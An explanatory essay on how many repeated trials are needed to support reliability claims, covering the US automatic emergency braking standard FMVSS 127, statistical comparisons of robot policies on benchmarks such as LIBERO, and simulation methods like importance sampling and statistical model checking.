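The Alliance argued that no manufacturer can control everything that changes between runs, including the age of the asphalt, cloud cover, dust, pollen, tyre and brake wear, headlamp aim and damage to the pedestrian mannequin. It also reported that friction on one surface fell from about 0.98 at 2 °C to 0.92 at 50 °C, and said such changes in ambient conditions could alter stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres or more.

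The stopping-distance formula gives a similar result, but only at the highest test speed. That drop in friction adds 2.6 metres to the stopping distance from 100 km/h and 0.7 metres from 50 km/h. A manufacturer could compensate for the 2.6 metres by making the car brake about a tenth of a second earlier, which is the time a car takes to cover that distance at 100 km/h.

Brake timing may be harder to deal with. In NHTSA's research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. That is 1.7 metres at 40 km/h, and would be 4.2 metres at 100 km/h if the timing varied as much. Some of this variation may come from differences between models rather than between runs of the same car.

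Manufacturers allow for such variation by designing a car to do better than the standard requires, a practice known as building in a compliance margin. The Alliance accepted that its members do this for ordinary brakes but argued that NHTSA had not considered how large the margin for automatic braking would have to be. If a rule sets no limit on the number of runs, the margin needed depends on how many runs the manufacturer expects. Suppose the distance left in front of the target follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. To succeed in 80% of runs, the car needs an average margin of 0.4 metres. For 99.9%, it needs about 1.5 metres. The extra metre does no harm in a test, but on the road it makes the car brake earlier and perhaps more often when it doesn't need to.

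### NHTSA's case for allowing no failures

The manufacturers' best precedent was FMVSS 135, the American standard for ordinary car brakes, which allows up to six attempts in some tests. NHTSA replied that the standard allows repeated attempts because a human driver presses the pedal. When it first proposed the standard in 1985, it said test drivers normally needed three or four stops to get a vehicle's best performance. With automatic braking, no driver's skill could affect the result, and a robot handles any pedal input.

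This distinction is reasonable. One success in six attempts shows what the brakes can do, but it is a very poor measure of how often they do it, since a car that succeeds half the time would pass the test 98% of the time. An automatic system has to work on the first attempt because there is no second one in a real emergency.

NHTSA also argued that repeat runs wouldn't solve most of the problems on the Alliance's list. Track surface, headlamp aim and mannequin design stay much the same from one run to the next. If an old track has too little grip for the car to stop, the car will probably fail all seven runs, so a five-of-seven rule won't help. The runs are correlated, which is also why 30 runs on one day provide much less evidence than 30 independent trials.

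The argument is less convincing for variation that does occur between runs, such as passing clouds or small differences in when the camera recognises the target. NHTSA says the manufacturer must build in enough margin for this variation. It expects cars designed for the standard to vary less than those it has tested, which is plausible, but nobody can check it until manufacturers build those cars.

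The Alliance also objected that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed. With no limit on the number of runs, the regulator could fail almost any car, just as a bad manufacturer could eventually pass. A car with a 0.1% chance of failing each run would take 1,000 runs on average to fail.

NHTSA refused to set a maximum number of runs because it considered any specific limit arbitrary. It said that FMVSS 127 tests as-new hardware rather than durability, and that it would treat a failure caused by wear as invalid. Neither point addresses a car in good condition that occasionally fails by chance. Excluding failed runs afterwards can also distort the result. NHTSA says it can identify wear through inspection, disassembly and further testing, but the standard would be clearer if it stated the criteria and the number of runs in advance.

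### Low-speed contact and false alarms

Manufacturers also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. Under that rule, the car that avoided the braking vehicle in two runs out of five would have succeeded in all five, and the lower bound on its success rate would have risen from 8% to 55%.

NHTSA refused because low-speed collisions still hurt people. It estimated that a pedestrian struck at up to 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 4% chance of a moderate one. Allowing such contact would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and 1 death each year. For collisions between vehicles, NHTSA acknowledged that its low-speed injury data were too limited for a precise estimate.

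A test that counts only collisions also favors cars that brake too readily. Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance warned that the no-contact rule would make cars brake for nonexistent dangers, and that drivers behind might hit those cars. FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation, but neither can show that false activations are rare. Testers would need about 30,000 ordinary encounters without a false activation to show with 95% confidence that a car brakes needlessly in fewer than one in 10,000.

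NHTSA concedes that it can't list every situation and repeat the tests often enough for a robust estimate. Its benefit calculation assumes that false alarms will be as common under the new rule as they are now. Manufacturers were concerned that false alarms would increase but had no data to show it, so NHTSA called the concern speculative and said it would deal with faulty systems through recalls. Whether false alarms will increase is still unknown, and a recall can only happen after cars have gone on sale.

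### The proposal to wait until 2031

The manufacturers did not accept the reply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the American law firm Nelson Mullins, quotes the Alliance's president calling it "a disastrous decision". Two years later, on 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the extension to preliminary tests of 2025 models, which show that current systems still do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024, NHTSA cited improving results as evidence that manufacturers could meet the 2029 date. Its administrator now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

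The proposal also clarifies how much the test speed may vary and adds procedures for checking that a car can detect a malfunction. The speed tolerance matters because, at a deceleration of 0.9 g, one extra kilometre per hour adds almost 0.9 metres to a stop from 100 km/h. The announcement mentions no change to the no-contact requirement and no allowance for failed runs, but NHTSA invites comments and performance data on needless braking and on whether the rule is practicable, so manufacturers can raise both arguments again. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final decision.

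Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it further endangers road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the delay especially confusing because the government is also speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

In December 2024, NHTSA decided to add pedestrian emergency braking and three other technologies to its consumer ratings, and to strengthen its evaluation of the systems already included, starting with 2026 models. It later postponed these changes to 2027 models (NHTSA, 2025).

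### A legal minimum is not an estimate

FMVSS 127 requires every car to avoid contact whenever NHTSA tests it according to the standard. It doesn't state a target failure probability or a confidence level, so a pass is not a statistical claim about reliability. For example, a car that fails once in 100 runs breaks the rule even though its results support a success rate of at least 95%, while one that passes its only run has not broken the rule even though its result only supports a success rate of at least 5%.

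A regulator has good reasons to write a standard this way. A single collision gives it clear grounds to act, and it doesn't have to argue with a manufacturer over whether a 4% failure rate is acceptable. The rule may also encourage manufacturers to aim for very high reliability, because they don't know how often NHTSA will test. The effect depends on how many runs they expect NHTSA to make.

If NHTSA makes only a few runs, it will seldom catch a car that fails rarely. Five runs have a 67% chance of exposing a car that fails in 20% of runs, a 23% chance if it fails in 5%, and a 5% chance if it fails in 1%. Manufacturers can run far more tests during development, so they are much better able to estimate the failure rate.

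### What a dry surface leaves out

NHTSA makes all its runs on dry pavement with good grip, no matter how many it makes. A car that brakes at 0.9 g, just early enough to stop half a metre short of the obstacle, might pass every run from 80 km/h. If it started braking at the same point on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, it would hit the obstacle at about 37 km/h. FMVSS 127 allows earlier braking on slippery roads but doesn't test whether a car can recognise them.

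Crash records give a rough idea of how much the tests leave out. NHTSA reports that 72% of fatal rear-end crashes and 74% of those causing injury happened in clear weather. If the share is similar for emergency stops, more than a quarter take place in weather that the tests exclude. The total variation distance between test and service conditions is then at least about 26%, so even a perfect record on the track could not rule out a failure rate of that size in service. The true rate may be much lower, since many cars will stop in light rain. But some stops in clear weather also differ from the tests, because the road may be wet or the tyres worn, while the tests use vehicles in as-new condition.

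NHTSA made a similar objection when manufacturers offered it data from elsewhere. Volkswagen had records of more than 12 million trips by more than 30,000 European cars, showing that drivers switched off automatic braking on fewer than 0.005% of those trips. NHTSA declined to rely on the records because American roads and driving habits differ, so even a precise estimate for European drivers might not apply to American ones.

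Testing on a watered surface as well would close part of the gap, but claiming a success rate of at least 95% on that surface would take another 59 runs without a failure.

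## Repeated trials of robots in the laboratory

Fifty-nine runs would be a large experiment in most robotics laboratories, where someone has to reset the objects and restart the robot after each trial. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The papers most often used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range as 10 to 60 trials.

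Researchers who do report an interval usually give a two-sided one, with 2.5% of the risk at each end:

| Successes | Observed success rate | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69.2–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.2–100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68.3–98.8% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 45.7–88.1% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 80.8–97.8% |

After 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower bound on the success rate is 83.2%. This is slightly below the one-sided bound of 86.1%, which corresponds to the 13.9% upper bound on the braking car's failure rate.

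### Meeting a target and beating a rival

Most robotics papers claim that one policy, the program that chooses the robot's movements, is better than another, rather than that a robot meets a target. A policy can be clearly better than another and still be unreliable. In one of Snyder and colleagues' experiments, a two-armed robot folded a towel successfully in 28 of 50 trials with an early version of a policy and in 46 of 50 after further training. The improvement is beyond reasonable doubt, but the upper bound on the better version's failure probability is still 17%.

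A comparison also takes more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose policy A truly succeeds in 60% of trials and policy B in 70%, and each gets *n* independent trials. The variance of the difference between their observed rates is

variance = (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n = 0.45 / n

The square root of this is the standard error. For a significant result at the two-sided 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

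0.10 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.45 / n)

n = (2.80 / 0.10)² × 0.45 ≈ 353

The researchers therefore need about 350 trials per policy, or 700 in total. Showing that policy B beats a fixed target of 60% would take only about 180. The number of trials depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| True success rates | Trials per policy for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | About 30 |
| 60% and 80% | About 80 |
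| 60% and 70% | About 350 |
| 60% and 65% | About 1,470 |
| 97% and 98% | About 3,800 |

With 20 trials each, policy A would score higher than policy B about one time in five, despite being ten points worse.

Measuring time as well as success can reduce the number of trials needed. Arkhangelskiy timed four policies as a robot arm moved objects between bins, and compared the whole distribution of times. This distinguished two pairs of policies with 25 and 30 runs per object, but not the two best policies from each other. Arkhangelskiy estimates that a pass/fail test would need 600 to 1,500 paired runs per object to detect a five-point difference. But two policies may differ in speed and still fail equally often, so a significant difference in times doesn't show that either one is safer.

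### Stopping a comparison early

Snyder and colleagues developed a test called STEP that lets researchers check the results after every pair of trials. As in Wald's sequential test, the stopping rule is fixed in advance, but researchers don't have to specify the two success rates.

1. Choose an error rate α and the largest number of trials per policy that the laboratory can afford.
2. Before testing, calculate how likely each possible tally of successes is if the two policies are equally good. Nobody knows what their shared success rate would be, so the program repeats this for about 100 values between 0 and 1.
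3. Spread α evenly over the trials. With α at 5% and a maximum of 100 trials, the chance of a false verdict may reach 0.5% by trial 10 and 2.5% by trial 50.
4. For each trial number, mark as many tallies as possible as reasons to stop, without exceeding that allowance. (On borderline tallies, the program stops with a calculated probability.)
5. Run each policy once and look up the tally. Stop if the program marked it, and otherwise continue up to the maximum.

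If the new policy is no better than the old one, the chance of ever declaring it better is at most α. An ordinary test doesn't guarantee this limit when researchers repeat it after every trial. When Snyder and colleagues did this in simulation with Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, the false-positive rate exceeded the intended 5%.

They used an error rate of 5% for the real robots and 1% for the simulated ones:

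| Task | Final success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel: early and later policy | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill: unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate: more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No verdict |
| Put a carrot on a plate: two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No verdict |
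| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than rival sequential methods, according to the paper. The three simulated tasks took 392 trials per policy with STEP, compared with 554 and 578 with the two rivals. Cube stacking accounts for all of the 32% saving over the slower rival. On the real robots STEP had no clear advantage, since the rivals needed 17 and 20 trials for the towel task and 7 and 8 for the spill task. Its main benefit there, which both rivals share, is that researchers can stop early without invalidating the result.

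Any method needs many trials to distinguish between policies that perform similarly. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if the true rates in the carrot tests equalled the observed ones, even an idealised test given those rates in advance would need about 500 trials per policy for roughly 80% power.

The guarantee also assumes that each trial starts from an independent draw of the conditions. The 50 towel trials used five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times, so they are good evidence about those five arrangements but much weaker evidence about a towel dropped at random.

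### The LIBERO audit

Simulated trials are much easier to run, but the improvements that researchers claim from them are often tiny. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is usually run with 500 trials in each of four groups. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. When they checked claims to have beaten the previous best score, they could show statistical significance for only 19.8% of them.

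Most papers publish only an overall success rate, which may not be enough to determine significance. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 trials and the new one in 490, from the same starting positions. A paired test ignores the trials in which both succeed or both fail. In its simplest form, it calculates

Z = (trials only the new policy passes − trials only the old one passes) / √(sum of the two)

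If the new policy corrects five of the old one's failures and adds none, Z is 5/√5 = 2.24, which is above the one-sided cut-off of 1.645. If it corrects all 15 but fails in ten other trials, the published scores are the same, but Z is 5/√25 = 1, which is not significant.

Jiang and colleagues called a gain provably significant only if it would be significant even with the least favourable overlap. The other 80% of claims aren't necessarily false, and publishing the outcome of each trial would resolve many of them. The provable share was higher on two other benchmarks, at 53.3% for RoboCasa and 73.7% for RoboTwin 2.0, partly because fewer papers report results on these benchmarks and the gaps between scores are larger.

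Other LIBERO results show that chance can easily produce an apparent gain. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one modification raised success on a group of tasks from 78.0% to 84.7%, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.144). *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that a rerun of another policy gave four scores that ranged from 1.1 points below the published values to 0.5 points above them.

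Choosing which version of a policy to report can have a larger effect. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model that identified each task by a number because it couldn't read instructions. It averaged 95.1% on LIBERO at the end of training, but 97.6% when they picked the best-scoring of several saved versions for each group of tasks. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so they picked the versions by their test scores, which its rules allow.

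### Measurements that another laboratory can repeat

Weng, Capito and colleagues take the perspective of a standards organisation that wants two laboratories to report the same result for the same robot. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025), they call a test repeatable if two independent runs return exactly the same number with at least a chosen probability. A statistical query is a procedure that estimates an average, such as a failure rate, from random samples.

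Two averages rarely match exactly, so the method rounds them:

1. The laboratories agree on an accuracy γ, a confidence level 1 − c and a repeatability, such as 90%.
2. They divide the scale of possible results into the same set of intervals. For 95% confidence and 90% repeatability, each interval is about 1.9γ wide.
3. Each laboratory runs trials until its average is within γ of the true value at the agreed confidence level.
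4. Each reports the midpoint of the interval that contains its average.

The stopping rule for step 3 is

γ ≥ √(2s² ln(2/c) / n) + 7R ln(2/c) / [3(n − 1)]

where s² is the variance of the results so far and *R* is the range of possible results. (The paper squares *R*, but its reported trial counts fit this standard form.) For a robot that succeeds in 90% of pass/fail trials, an accuracy of five points would take about 560 trials. Rounding adds up to 4.7 points of error, so the reported rate could be almost ten points off.

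Weng and colleagues tested how precisely a humanoid robot could return its hand to the same point. They repeated the whole measurement 200 times, using 598 to 601 movements each time, and got the same answer in 98% of cases. ISO's standard for industrial robots recommends only 20 to 50 movements. Most of the movements in Weng and colleagues' test were needed because they assumed that errors could be as large as 6 mm. That assumption alone requires more than 500 movements, even if the hand always stops in the same place.

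A walking humanoid was scored on how closely it followed speed commands, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The first measurement, from 240 tests over three days, gave a score of 0.39. A second measurement a week later, from 222 tests in one day with a different sampling method, gave the same score. In a driving simulation, 95 of 100 pairs of crash-risk estimates agreed.

These results are encouraging, but the 90% guarantee can't hold for every robot. If the true average lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, each laboratory's estimate is about equally likely to fall in either one, so the laboratories agree only about half the time, however many trials they run. Weng and colleagues say their guarantee applies to any fixed set of intervals, but their proof treats the boundaries' position as random.

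Rounding can also exaggerate small differences. The walking robot scored 0.47 in simulation and 0.39 in reality, which the paper describes as a clear discrepancy. But scores were rounded to intervals about 0.076 wide, so these two are adjacent and the true values could be close together.

### Why two laboratories reach different verdicts

Laboratories can disagree by chance alone. Suppose two laboratories each require 59 trials without a failure to support a 95% success rate, and both test a robot that truly succeeds 99% of the time. Each has a 55% chance of passing the robot, so they reach opposite verdicts 49% of the time. Similarly, if two laboratories comparing policies each have 80% power to detect a real difference, exactly one will find it 32% of the time.

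More trials reduce this kind of disagreement, but they can't correct a difference in the equipment. Snyder and colleagues first ran the carrot task with a software fault that kept the policies' gripper-rotation commands from reaching the robot properly. One policy succeeded in 61% of trials and the other in 83%, and the difference was significant under STEP after 61 trials each. After they fixed the fault, the policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of trials, and STEP gave no verdict after 100 trials each. A laboratory that missed the fault would have published the first result, which was statistically sound but came from a faulty robot.

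Laboratories may also score the same behaviour differently. In the carrot task, a trial counted as a failure if the robot hit the back wall or pressed too hard on the table, even if the carrot ended up on the plate. Time limits also affect scores, and Jiang and colleagues found that several policies had published scores based on longer limits than the benchmark's standard one.

Even the choice of computer can affect a simulated trial. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same policy on LIBERO with two different processors, the simulated motion diverged in all ten tasks. In five of them, the divergence also changed the camera images and the robot's actions.

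### Randomising and pairing trials

Physical robots add conditions that drift during a session. Gerstenberg and Steinert (2019), in *Development and Verification of a Simulation for Leveraging Results*, describe a small LEGO robot that pushes cubes off a white area. They say that to compare programs fairly, testers must repeat the starting positions accurately and keep the battery charge and motor friction equal. The robot recognises the edge of the white area by how much light the surface reflects, so a dirty or replaced sheet could change where it turns. Even the robot's two identical light sensors gave slightly different readings.

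Such drift can easily look like a difference between policies. Suppose a laboratory tests one policy 50 times in the morning and a second policy 50 times in the afternoon. The policies are equally good, but a draining battery and a worn gripper reduce the success rate from 80% in the morning to 60% in the afternoon. The laboratory then has about a 60% chance of declaring the morning's policy significantly better.

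Randomising the order of trials spreads the drift over both policies. Snyder and colleagues did this and tried to keep the lighting constant. Where possible, someone who had not demonstrated the task for training evaluated their trials. In Arkhangelskiy's protocol, the policies rotate at random within a session and the operator does not know which one is running. An operator who knew might place an object slightly more favourably for one policy or give it more time.

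In a paired comparison, both policies start each trial from the same arrangement. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares two policies this way on 10,030 simulated trials. Only the new policy succeeded in 661 trials and only the old one in 484, a gain of 1.8 percentage points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without pairing, the same precision would have taken about 2.2 times as many trials. On a real robot, the saving depends on how accurately the operator can restore each arrangement.

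Randomising and pairing trials makes the comparison between two policies fair, but doesn't make either policy's failure rate representative. If all the trials take place under the same lamps, on the same floor and with a freshly charged battery, both policies may benefit equally from those conditions. A claim about one robot's failure probability needs trials spread over different days, as with the braking car, and also over different operators, floors and battery levels.

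### From the laboratory to other places

A precisely measured success rate may change greatly when the test objects change. In the spill-cleaning task, Snyder and colleagues' robot succeeded in 80% of trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, which were like those in its training. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the same policy succeeded in only 28%.

Larger simulated tests show that a success rate measured over many trials can still fall when the tasks change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard LIBERO trials, or 96.8%, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. On 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, its success rate was 80.0%. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), policies that scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0% when the researchers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings.

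Even ordinary changes can lower success. When Jiang and colleagues moved blocks to new positions within the training range in CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. But drawing new starting positions for LIBERO from its usual generator changed success by less than one point. Repeating a benchmark with fresh samples therefore gives little warning of how a policy will perform under slightly different conditions.

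A laboratory success rate also combines failures with very different consequences. Dropping a carrot on the counter and hitting the wall each count as one failure, although only the collision might injure someone. A safety claim therefore needs a separate count of harmful failures.

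## Repeated runs in simulation

Simulated collisions injure nobody, so engineers can run as many trials as they need to count a simulated car's harmful failures. They can complete thousands of trials overnight and choose the road friction for each one. The calculations for track tests still apply, but the resulting bounds are for the simulated car. Engineers need physical trials to learn how well those bounds apply to the real car.

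### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates how often a model of a system meets a formal requirement by running the model many times. For the braking car it works like this:

1. State the requirement as a rule that a program can check against the record of a run. For example, the car's speed must reach zero within ten seconds of the obstacle coming into view, and the gap to the obstacle must stay above zero throughout.
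2. Build a model in which friction, braking delay and sensor noise each have a probability distribution.
3. Draw a value for each, run the model and let the program score the run.
4. Repeat until a stopping rule, chosen in advance, ends the test.

The model in step 2 is often the weak point. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that many such methods need an explicit list of the system's states and the probability of moving between them. Nobody can write such a list for a busy street without heavy simplification. The team prefers to sample scenarios from models learned from driving data, but this doesn't change the number of runs needed.

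When to stop running simulations depends on what the engineers want to know. Wald's sequential test suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether the failure probability is below 1%. If they want to estimate the failure probability, they can use the Okamoto-Hoeffding formula to set the number of runs in advance.

### The Okamoto–Hoeffding count

Let *p* be the true failure probability and p̂ the share of *n* independent runs that fail. The engineers want the chance that p̂ misses *p* by ε or more to be at most δ. Score each run *X* as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For any positive number λ, Markov's inequality gives

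P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) × [average of e^(λ(X − p))]ⁿ

Hoeffding proved that the average in brackets is at most e^(λ²/8), whatever the value of *p*. The right-hand side is then at most e^(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest when λ = 4ε and equals e^(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same limit, so the engineers need 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this is 3.689 divided by 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. That is about 62 times the 299 failure-free trials that support a 1% claim. Most of the difference comes from allowing for any failure probability, including 50%, where results scatter most:

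| What the engineers want | Runs |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if no run fails | 299 |
| Estimate a rate near 1% to within one point | About 380 |
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within one point | About 9,600 |
| Estimate any rate to within one point, guaranteed by the formula | 18,445 |

The second and third rows use the bell-curve approximation, which is rough for the second because only about four runs would fail.

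The larger count is better when engineers have little idea how often the system fails and want a guaranteed margin of error before they start. The failure-free count is better when they expect almost no failures and only need to show that the rate is below a target. Engineers who have already completed 18,445 runs without a failure should report the Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.016%, because it is much tighter than the Okamoto–Hoeffding margin of one percentage point.

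### One hundred replications of a smart vehicle

Some researchers take their number of runs from survey statistics. Zavala, Franch and colleagues (2018), in *SACRE*, simulated a car that monitors its driver's eyes, face position, heart rate and grip on the wheel. If the driver seems drowsy, the car vibrates the seat, sounds an alarm or turns on lane-keeping support. SACRE is software that rewrites the rules for these responses when something unexpected happens, such as a sensor fault. The researchers tested it in six scenarios and used this formula to decide how often to repeat each one:

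n = Z²Npq / [e²(N − 1) + Z²pq]

Pollsters use the formula to decide how many members of a population of *N* to interview. Zavala and colleagues set *Z* to 1.96 for 95% confidence, *p* and *q* to 0.5, and the acceptable error *e* to 0.1. They set *N* to 10,950, the number of trips in 15 years at two a day. These inputs do give 95.2, and the researchers ran each scenario 100 times.

However, an acceptable error of 0.1 means plus or minus ten percentage points. A system that responded correctly in half of the runs could have a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 60%. The number of trips barely affects the number of runs required, which would rise only to 96 if the trips were unlimited. Even if all 100 runs had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3%, or more than 300 of the 10,950 trips.

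The formula is for proportions, but one of the study's main results was an average response time. For an average, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √n. In the slowest scenario, SACRE took 30.3 seconds on average to change its rules, with a standard deviation of 5.4 seconds, so 100 runs gave a margin of about 1.1 seconds. That is good precision for this software on this computer. But the sensor readings came from files the researchers had prepared, and each scenario apparently replayed the same file 100 times. The runs therefore provide almost no information about how SACRE would respond to a different driver.

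### Three ways to analyse random runs

In *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, Mandrioli and Maggio (2021) used randomly varied inputs to test programs that adjust their own settings as conditions change, and compared three ways of analysing the results. Their first program passes requests from chronically ill patients to medical services that sometimes fail. In each of 500 simulated runs, they recorded the average number of attempts per request.

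The Monte Carlo method averages the results. The mean was about 1.45 attempts and barely changed after the first 25 runs, but a mean is little help in judging how bad a single run could be.

Extreme value theory fits a curve to the largest results and extrapolates from it. A paper by He and colleagues describes its use in traffic research, where researchers use the time gaps between vehicles crossing the same spot to estimate the chance of a gap of zero, which is a crash. Mandrioli and Maggio used the theory to estimate the chance that a run of the patient program would average more than 1.9 attempts. They got 0.92% when they fitted the curve to the 100 largest results, but 0.37% when they fitted it to the 25 largest. The theory provides no way to choose between these figures.

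Scenario theory, which comes from control engineering, uses only the worst result. For a single measurement it amounts to Wilks's method, with the failure-free formula under another name, so it needs just as many runs. The worst of the 500 runs averaged 2.081 attempts, so Mandrioli and Maggio could say with 99.996% confidence that at most 2% of future runs would be worse. Half as many runs would have given 99.4% confidence. They reported similar results for two other programs:

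| Program | Runs | Worst result | Future runs that may be worse | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient requests | 500 | 2.081 attempts per request | 2% | 99.996% |
| Video compression (best overall strategy) | 160 | Picture-quality error of 0.178 | 3% | 99.2% |
| City traffic routing | 300 | Trips 3.02 times as long as on empty roads | 3% | 99.99% |

They also state that 160 runs support a limit of 1% with 96% confidence, but the formula gives only 80%.

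Unlike extreme value theory, scenario theory requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Mandrioli and Maggio object to Monte Carlo averages because nobody knows in general how quickly they converge. This objection doesn't apply to pass/fail runs, because the Okamoto–Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson formulas give a confidence level for any number of runs.

The worst result is also a poor basis for comparing two systems. Without adaptive routing, the worst trips in the traffic simulation took 3.06 times as long as on empty roads. Mandrioli and Maggio conclude that the routing brings no relevant benefit, but this figure and the one with routing each come from a single run out of 300. Comparing averages would probably have been more informative.

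All three methods assume independent runs. The first version of the study (2020) warns that continuous tests of a program already in service may not be independent, and suggests a delay between them.

### Why rare failures defeat plain sampling

Simulation is most attractive for failures too rare to find on a track, but plain random sampling soon becomes too slow for these as well. The standard error of an estimated failure probability, as a fraction of the probability itself, is

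relative error = √[(1 − p) / (np)]

For small *p*, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs, or more than three years on one processor at a second per run. Getting within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence takes about 384 million runs. About three million runs without a failure are enough to show that the failure probability is below one in a million, but they would not be enough to estimate how far below.

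He and colleagues mention thresholds of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft. Measuring failure rates this low with 10% relative error would take a million items and 100 billion flight hours.

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by proving mathematically that the system is safe in some conditions and sampling only the rest. Suppose a proof covers 90% of emergency stops, and the target is a failure rate of 0.1% overall. The car can then fail in up to 1% of the remaining stops and still meet the target, so 299 clean runs are enough instead of 2,995. He and colleagues propose this combination, but acknowledge that such proofs are very hard to obtain for complex AI models. The engineers also need to know that the remaining stops make up only 10% of the total.

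### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions much more common in the simulation than in service, then corrects for this with weights. With s(θ) and t(θ) as the shares of condition θ in service and in the simulation, each run gets the weight

w = s(θ) / t(θ)

The engineers estimate the failure probability in service by adding up the weights of the failed runs and dividing by the total number of runs.

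Suppose, with invented numbers, that black ice occurs in one emergency stop in 100,000. The car fails in 10% of stops on black ice and never fails elsewhere, so its failure probability is one in a million. The engineers simulate 2,000 stops and put half of them on black ice:

| Condition | Share in service | Share in simulation | Weight | Runs | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black ice | 0.001% | 50% | 0.00002 | 1,000 | 100 |
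| Everything else | 99.999% | 50% | 2 | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, which is one in a million. Its relative error is just under 10%, so 2,000 weighted runs are as precise as 100 million ordinary ones. But the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of black ice. If black ice actually occurs in one stop in 20,000, the true failure probability is five times the estimate.

A poor choice of sampling distribution can hide failures. Suppose low sun also blinds the camera in one in 10,000 of the other stops, and the car then fails one time in 20. This adds five failures per million stops, bringing the true rate to about six per million. The 1,000 simulated runs without black ice have a 99.5% chance of including none of these failures. The engineers would then report one failure per million, with an apparent relative error of 10%. In the few campaigns where one of these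 failures occurred, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about one in 1,000.

If the simulation did not include low sun, more runs would not correct the estimate. Engineers can do a separate set of runs in which low sun is common, but only if someone suspects that it matters.

He and colleagues also mention splitting, which copies the runs that come closest to failure and continues them with fresh random events. Suppose the engineers define six stages of increasing danger, and a run has a 10% chance of reaching each stage from the previous one. The overall failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, give a relative error of 10%. Splitting works well if the car fails after a series of closer and closer misses. It does little to find failures where the camera suddenly does not detect the obstacle, because nothing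 earlier in the run shows that a failure is near.

Faster sampling matters partly because developers keep updating the software. He et al. argue that a single update can change a system's behaviour so much that engineers have to repeat the whole assessment.

### Repeats that add no new conditions

Many simulated runs may cover only a few different situations. In *DART*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated an electric off-road vehicle that jumps off ramps and corrects its angle in the air by speeding up or slowing down its wheels. They calculated which combinations of angle and rotation at takeoff allow a good landing. To check the calculation, they tested 25 takeoff states five times each, for 125 jumps.

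Of the 62 jumps that fell within the calculated limits, 61 landed within five degrees of the target angle. If these were independent random trials, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 7.4%. But Hu and colleagues state that repeats from the same state are "not independent samples". The 62 jumps could have come from as few as 13 states, one of which produced a failure. Counting states instead of jumps raises the bound to about 32%. Even this bound doesn't apply to real driving, because the researchers chose the states to surround the calculated limits, not to match the jumps a driver would make.

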